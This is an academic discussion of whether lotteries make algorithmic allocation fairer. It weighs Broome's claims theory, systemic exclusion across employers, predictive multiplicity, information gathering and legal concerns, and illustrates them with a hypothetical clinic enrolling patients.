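Economists call equality in people's prospects before a draw ex ante fairness, and equality in what they actually receive ex post fairness. The expected group errors in the earlier sections are ex ante quantities. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies the ex ante view by treating a single allocation as if the decision-maker repeated it many times. This reasoning suits group errors in a large clinic that makes a separate draw for each patient, but it suits an individual patient less well, because the patient usually faces the draw once.

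Ex ante fairness is also very easy to achieve. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), a survey, points out that giving every item to one person chosen at random satisfies it, since nobody expects to gain more from another person's share than from their own. Randomising cannot improve ex post fairness. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves this for goods that arrive one at a time. If a randomised procedure guarantees some level of fairness in every outcome, a deterministic one can guarantee it too, essentially because fixing the random numbers in advance makes the procedure deterministic.

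A designer can ask for fairness both before and after the draw. The survey describes an algorithm by Freeman and colleagues that leaves nobody envious before the draw. After it, any envy would disappear if the envied person gave up a single item. The clinic can do something similar by drawing separately for each patient, which keeps the realised group errors close together. But a single place cannot be shared, so the clinic cannot limit the difference between a patient who wins and one who loses.

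### Claims to a scarce good

The philosopher John Broome offered a theory to explain the feeling about fairness that Diamond reported. In his theory, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, for instance because of need, desert or a promise. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. It concerns only how people are treated relative to each other, so if two people have equal claims to one place, giving it to neither of them is perfectly fair.

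Broome does not recommend leaving the place empty, because that helps nobody, and claims ought to be satisfied as well as treated equally. A lottery is a compromise. The outcome is unequal, but each person has the same chance, which partly meets the requirement of equal treatment. Giving the place directly to one of them would not meet it at all.

Broome's theory also allows other considerations to outweigh fairness. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. But he thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing a coin, because the good of saving more people outweighs the unfairness.

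Critics have asked how a chance can make up for a good that someone never receives. Piller discusses a rival account by Kornhauser and Sager, in which a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal shares of probability. Piller objects that dividing a cake leaves nothing over, whereas dividing the probability of getting it still leaves a whole cake, which one person gets. On Piller's reading, Broome avoids this problem because a losing claimant's claim remains unsatisfied. The lottery partly satisfies the requirement to treat claimants equally, and this does not depend on chances being valuable in themselves.

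Fairness is harder to judge when people's claims are unequal. Broome proposes a weighted lottery, in which everyone has some chance and people with stronger claims have better chances. Brad Hooker objects with the case of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. He sees no reason to take any risk of the medicine going to the second person, even if the first had 999 chances in 1,000. Piller agrees about the case but thinks Broome's theory can accommodate it. A lottery risks satisfying the weaker claim and neglecting the stronger one. That unfairness is serious when the claims are far apart and minor when they are close, so the theory favours a lottery only when the claims are similar.

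The scarce-places lottery fits this theory well. There are not enough places, and the clinic cannot tell people with a middle result apart, so it has to treat their claims as equal.

The balancing lottery fits less well, because the clinic could enrol everyone. The conflict is between people whom the clinic cannot tell apart but who need opposite decisions. A middle result is shared by 400 people, 200 in each group. Enrolling them all is right for 260 and wrong for 140, and turning them all away reverses this. A coin gives each of them the same chance of the right decision, but Broome's verdict on the five and the one suggests enrolling them all. A defender of the coin has to add that 120 of the 140 people harmed by enrolling everyone are red, and that this concentration in one group matters morally.

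Broome's theory gives even less support to the gap-closing lottery. It can explain why a clinic that has decided to enrol 3/8 of the people with a low result should give each of them the same chance, but not why the number should be 3/8. Everyone with a low result who needs a place has a claim to one, and the lottery turns away five in eight of them although places are available. The others have no claim based on need, and under 0-1 loss enrolling them is a mistake. The clinic chose 3/8 to close the gap between the groups, but no individual has a claim to their group having a particular error rate.

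### Being refused everywhere

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply Broome's theory to algorithms that rank people for jobs, benefits or medical treatment. They turn it into two conditions. People with stronger claims must have a better chance than people with weaker ones, and everyone with some claim must have some chance. Picking the top scorers fails both, because everyone below the cut-off has no chance, however strong their claim. A lottery with equal odds fails the first condition.

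The scarce-places lottery also fails, since people with a low result cannot win, even though 20% of them need a place. If the groups were equally large and the clinic made each person's chance proportional to the need rate for their result, it would enrol 19% of people with a low result, 52% with a middle result and 80% with a high result. The share of places going to people who need them would fall from 79% to 69%. To limit this loss and answer Hooker's objection, Jain and colleagues propose partial lotteries, which give places outright to the people with the strongest claims and randomise among the rest. If the clinic enrolled everyone with a high result and held a weighted lottery among everyone else for the remaining places, the share would be 76%.

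Their argument about several institutions does not depend on Broome. They report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier, HireVue, for automated hiring. When employers use similar models, they tend to reject the same people. Suppose 100 equally qualified applicants apply to ten employers, each of which interviews 25, for a total of 250 interviews. If all ten use the same ranking, 75 applicants get no interview. If each employer draws lots independently, about six get none.

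Some philosophers argue that the real moral problem with arbitrary algorithms is that they can shut people out of a whole area of life. One employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason may not wrong them, since they can apply elsewhere, but they lose that option when every employer rejects them for the same reason. The harm can also build up over time if one success makes the next more likely.

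Jain and colleagues simulated institutions that each choose a quarter of the applicants, using slightly different estimates of the same claims. They call the share of people whom every institution turns down the systemic exclusion rate. When the claims followed a bell curve and there were more than two institutions, a partial lottery cut this rate by more than 20% while lowering the expected share of successful selections by two percentage points.

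This argument applies to scarce goods that several institutions hand out separately. It doesn't apply to a single clinic with enough places, where second chances disturb the balance between group errors that the lottery was meant to produce, as discussed earlier for repeat applicants. The argument also requires independent draws. If institutions used a shared secret key to turn the same identifiers into random numbers, they would reject the same unlucky people every time.

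### When claims are uncertain

Jain and colleagues also defend randomising on the grounds that predictions are uncertain, and an institution that always follows them will repeat the same mistakes about the same people.

Uncertainty alone doesn't show that a lottery makes better choices. In their 2025 paper on grant funding, Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a complete probability model of its reviews and of the proposals' quality can always maximise its expected utility without randomising. The Swiss National Science Foundation gives the uncertainty in its estimates as the reason for its lottery, but it represents that uncertainty with such a model, so on its own assumptions the lottery may lower the quality of what it funds. Goldberg and colleagues find a reason to randomise only when the funder cannot put trustworthy probabilities on quality and wants to protect against the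 worst case.

Jain and colleagues reply that a lottery may only appear to make selection worse, because the estimates that rank one person above another are unreliable. They tested this on 2003 data about 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no assistance. They imagined a programme with places for a quarter of these people, aimed at those who would stay unemployed for at least a year.

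They tried two main ways of choosing whom to randomise:

1. A lottery near the cut-off gave half of the places to the people with the highest predictions and drew lots for the other half among the next group down.
2. A lottery based on disagreement trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place. The others whom at least one model put there entered a lottery, with chances proportional to the number of models that did.

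Choosing the highest predictions reached the target group 63.3% of the time, averaged over three types of model. The first lottery lowered that by 0.8 percentage points. With random forests, the second lottery allocated 32% of the places by chance and lowered the figure from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery near the cut-off that randomised the same share of places lowered it to 63.7%. The second lottery had a larger effect with decision trees, whose predictions varied more. It randomised 74% of the places and lowered the figure from 62.9% to 61.5%.

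These losses are small partly because the models were not very good. Long-term unemployment affected 44% of the people in the data, so about 44% of people chosen entirely at random would have been in the programme's target group. The losses from a lottery would be larger where predictions separate people well. The results still support randomising among people whom the models cannot reliably rank, especially when the benefit is scarce.

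### Known mistakes and more information

The gap-closing lottery randomises among people whose need is less uncertain. In case 1, the clinic is least sure about people with a middle result, 55% of whom need the programme, but it enrols all of them. It holds the lottery among people with a low result, 80% of whom do not need the programme, because enrolling them closes the gap with the least overall loss.

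Noriega-Campero and colleagues object that the people who lose out in lotteries that equalise errors are not necessarily those whose cases are uncertain, so the chance of a mistake no longer matches how hard a person is to classify. They mainly criticise Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds. When that method adjusts yes-or-no predictions, a near-certain case is as likely to be reversed as a borderline one. When it uses random cut-offs for scores, the lottery does not affect people with the highest and lowest scores.

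What Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose instead, collecting more information, resembles a doctor ordering more tests when a diagnosis is unclear. In the simpler version, the decision-maker collects a different number of facts about members of each group. In the individual version, it proceeds one person at a time:

1. Collect a first fact about the person and estimate their probability of being type 1.
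2. If the probability is above an upper limit or below a lower one, stop and decide.
3. Otherwise collect the next fact and estimate again.
4. Stop when either limit is reached, no facts are left or further facts no longer make the estimate much more certain.

The estimates come from a random forest. When a tree splits on a missing fact, the program follows both branches and averages the results. The designer then searches for cutoffs that give the groups equal error rates.

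Suppose the clinic in case 1 can order an examination that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the person's group or need. It still enrols everyone with a middle or high result, but now it examines everyone with a low result and enrols those whose examination is positive. Of 400 blue people with a low result, 120 need a place. Without the examination the clinic misses all 120, and with it the clinic misses 12 and wrongly enrols 28. Of 400 red people with a low result, 40 need a place, and the examination reduces the number missed from 40 to 4 but wrongly enrols 36. The red error stays at 0.20 and the blue error falls from 0.26 to 0.18, compared with 0.32 for both groups under the gap-closing lottery. The clinic does not need to know anyone's group, but it has to examine 40% of its patients.

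If the clinic examined only people with a middle result, about whom it is least sure, the errors would fall to 0.10 for red people and 0.22 for blue people. Both groups would be better off, but the gap between them would double from 0.06 to 0.12. Collecting information about the people the clinic is least sure of therefore does not necessarily equalise the groups' errors, so the designer has to search for suitable limits.

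Noriega-Campero and colleagues compared the methods on data from 70,305 Mexican households, the incomes of 49,000 adults, 1,000 German credit applicants and 906 heart patients. With the same average amount of information per person, the group version had substantially lower false positive and false negative rates than randomising, in both groups. The individual version tended to do better still. In the Mexican data, for example, urban households were easier to classify than rural ones, so the designer could use a limited budget better by collecting more information about rural households.

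The comparison assumes that information is limited and that every fact counts equally towards the limit. It is less relevant to a decision-maker who already uses every fact available. More information also cannot always equalise the groups, since in the income data no choice of information budgets and cut-offs gave both groups the same pair of error rates. Two of the datasets are small, with test sets of about 200 people. Collecting facts can also require people to spend money or time or give up privacy, and if one group is harder to classify, its members have to do more of this. Noriega-Campero and colleagues leave open how far their method reduces unfairness within groups.

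A clinic that can order another test at a reasonable price has little excuse for using the gap-closing lottery, and the same is largely true of the balancing lottery. Even with better tests, the clinic would still need the scarce-places lottery when more people qualify than it can enrol.

### Equally good models that disagree

A deterministic model's decisions can also depend on chance, although critics of lotteries sometimes assume that they are based on merit. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this dependence can be. Many training algorithms start from a random number, or seed, which affects the resulting model. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions for particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

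Group errors don't show which people a model gets wrong. For example, five models could each be wrong about a different fifth of each group. All five would have an error of 0.20 in both groups, but each person would get the wrong decision from exactly one of them, so whoever chose the model would also choose who got the wrong decision. Long and colleagues prove that, if the designer may use any model, such sets of perfectly fair models exist for any dataset in which the groups are not too small.

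To measure the problem in practice, they then trained ten models with different seeds and adjusted each to equalise error rates between groups, using several standard methods, including the reductions method. In a task that predicted students' performance, the original models mostly agreed about each student. After the adjustment, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. On Brazilian exam data, the adjustment cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Judged by those figures alone, the adjustment was a clear success. Not every method caused this much disagreement, and the models produced by one of them agreed on 90% of people.

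A constraint can leave more disagreement between models even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues explain this with a cut-off on a single score. Without the constraint, one cut-off is best. The constraint rules it out, and the best remaining choices are two equally accurate cut-offs, one on each side of it. People with scores between the two get a different decision depending on which one the designer happens to choose.

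Long and colleagues want to remove this arbitrariness by averaging the models' scores. In the example with five models, a majority vote would be right about everybody, because four of the five are right about each person. Real models often make the same mistakes, so averaging helps less, but averages still agree with each other much more than single models do. Averages of 30 models on the Brazilian data, and of 17 on the student data, varied no more than the unadjusted models. The averages still met the fairness constraint in these tests, though this is not guaranteed in general.

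Jain and colleagues use nearly the same evidence to argue for a lottery. They say that if some good models would select a person and others would not, that person should have a chance. Averaging the models' scores is better when the institution can serve everyone who qualifies, because it gives more accurate and consistent decisions. But every institution that uses a similar average will then always refuse someone whose average score is just below the cut-off. Jain and colleagues want to prevent this exclusion when the good is scarce.

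Accidental randomness weakens the claim that a deterministic rule spares people from chance, though it does not justify adding more randomness. A random seed settles many people's cases in one unannounced draw, while an official lottery has published odds that an auditor can check. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about human judges, who often disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions. They don't accept this inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because it may follow social prejudice and nothing ensures that people's chances match their claims.

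### Different decisions for identical people

When two patients have the same test result and only one wins a place, the other can fairly say that nothing about the two of them explains the difference. In the scarce-places lottery, the clinic can reasonably reply that it could not enrol both, and that any other way of choosing would also have used something irrelevant, such as who arrived first.

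This reply fails when the clinic has enough places, because the clinic could have treated the two patients alike. Jain and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude criminal justice from their argument, because a defendant's guilt does not depend on a comparison with other defendants. A court must therefore judge each case separately, and randomising the verdict would be unfair. Their reasoning seems to extend to any decision that doesn't ration anything. It would count against using a lottery to equalise pre-trial detention rates, and it also counts against the balancing and gap-closing lotteries.

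A defender of the balancing lottery can answer that the two seemingly identical patients differ in need, and that the clinic will make some mistakes about people with a middle result whatever it does. The lottery changes how those mistakes are spread between red and blue people. That is a reason to use it, but the reason concerns the groups and may not satisfy the person who loses.

#### Giving reasons

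Laws sometimes require an institution to explain a refusal. An explanation can help a person correct false data, show them what to change before reapplying, or expose an illegal ground such as race. A clinic that uses a lottery can still do much of this by telling a patient their test result and the chance of enrolment it gave them. The patient can then dispute the result or have the draw audited, but the clinic cannot give a reason why this patient was not enrolled and another was.

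It can still give a reason for holding the lottery. People can easily understand and accept that there were 100 places for 200 people with the same results. It is harder to explain to a patient who went through unnecessary treatment that the programme enrolled some people who probably did not need it, in order to equalise two error rates.

#### What the law looks at

A lottery that gives the same chance to everyone with the same covariates does not treat anyone differently because of their group. But many rules for equalised odds randomise only one group's decisions, so a person's chance depends on their group. Under US anti-discrimination law, this raises the same issue of disparate treatment as separate cut-offs would.

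In an equal-odds lottery, each group's share of the winners is, on average, the same as its share of the entrants, so a disparate impact challenge would probably focus on how people qualified to enter. An employer could defend the draw itself by showing that the entrants were equally suitable, but not if it knew that some were clearly better than others.

Some institutions must treat similar claimants alike, because of a legal mandate or their own commitment. Fang and colleagues give this as one reason a planner might stay close to an existing lottery instead of replacing it with a cut-off. For such an institution, the lottery is the accepted form of equal treatment, and a sharp cut-off would need justifying. Fang and colleagues add that a cut-off encourages people to manipulate what they report, because a small change in a report can decide the outcome.

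### Lotteries in use and what people think of them

Public bodies use lotteries to allocate many goods. Besides the visas and school places mentioned earlier, Fang and colleagues list car licences and Medicaid coverage in Oregon. Jain and colleagues add medical school admissions and COVID-19 treatments. In their 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues name further research funders that use lotteries, including the European Research Council, the Austrian Science Fund and the Swedish agency Formas. Some computer science conferences draw lots to decide which accepted papers get an oral presentation.

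Funders often give practical reasons for using lotteries. Several say a lottery saves time, because reviewers no longer have to argue over tiny differences between proposals near the funding line. The UK Metascience Unit says panellists can "agree to disagree". Supporters also hope that lotteries will help unusual ideas and limit reviewers' favouritism.

Some of these lotteries don't respect differences in merit. Goldberg and colleagues object that an equal lottery among all proposals above a threshold, which many funders use, can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. Such a lottery also fails the first condition of Jain and colleagues, because a stronger claim doesn't improve the chance of funding among the proposals entered.

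Surveys that Goldberg and colleagues cite found that most PhD-level scientists support some randomisation in awarding grants. This finding may not hold for patients or job applicants. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a large, mostly American sample of online workers compared people who might receive a service. The study did not test lotteries, but it found that judgements of fairness depended on what was being allocated. Respondents thought it fair to consider a person's upbringing when allocating affordable housing, but not when allocating a COVID-19 medicine. Their judgements also varied with their politics.

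How much people's needs differ probably matters too. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) suggests that lotteries are arguably a fairer procedure than ranking people by priority, but that they may be ethically or politically unworkable when some people's needs are much more acute than others'. This is close to Hooker's point about the life and the finger.

All of these lotteries ration something scarce. Their use and scientists' support for them are evidence that people can accept lotteries for scarce places, but provide almost no evidence about whether patients would accept a lottery meant to equalise the error rates of two groups.
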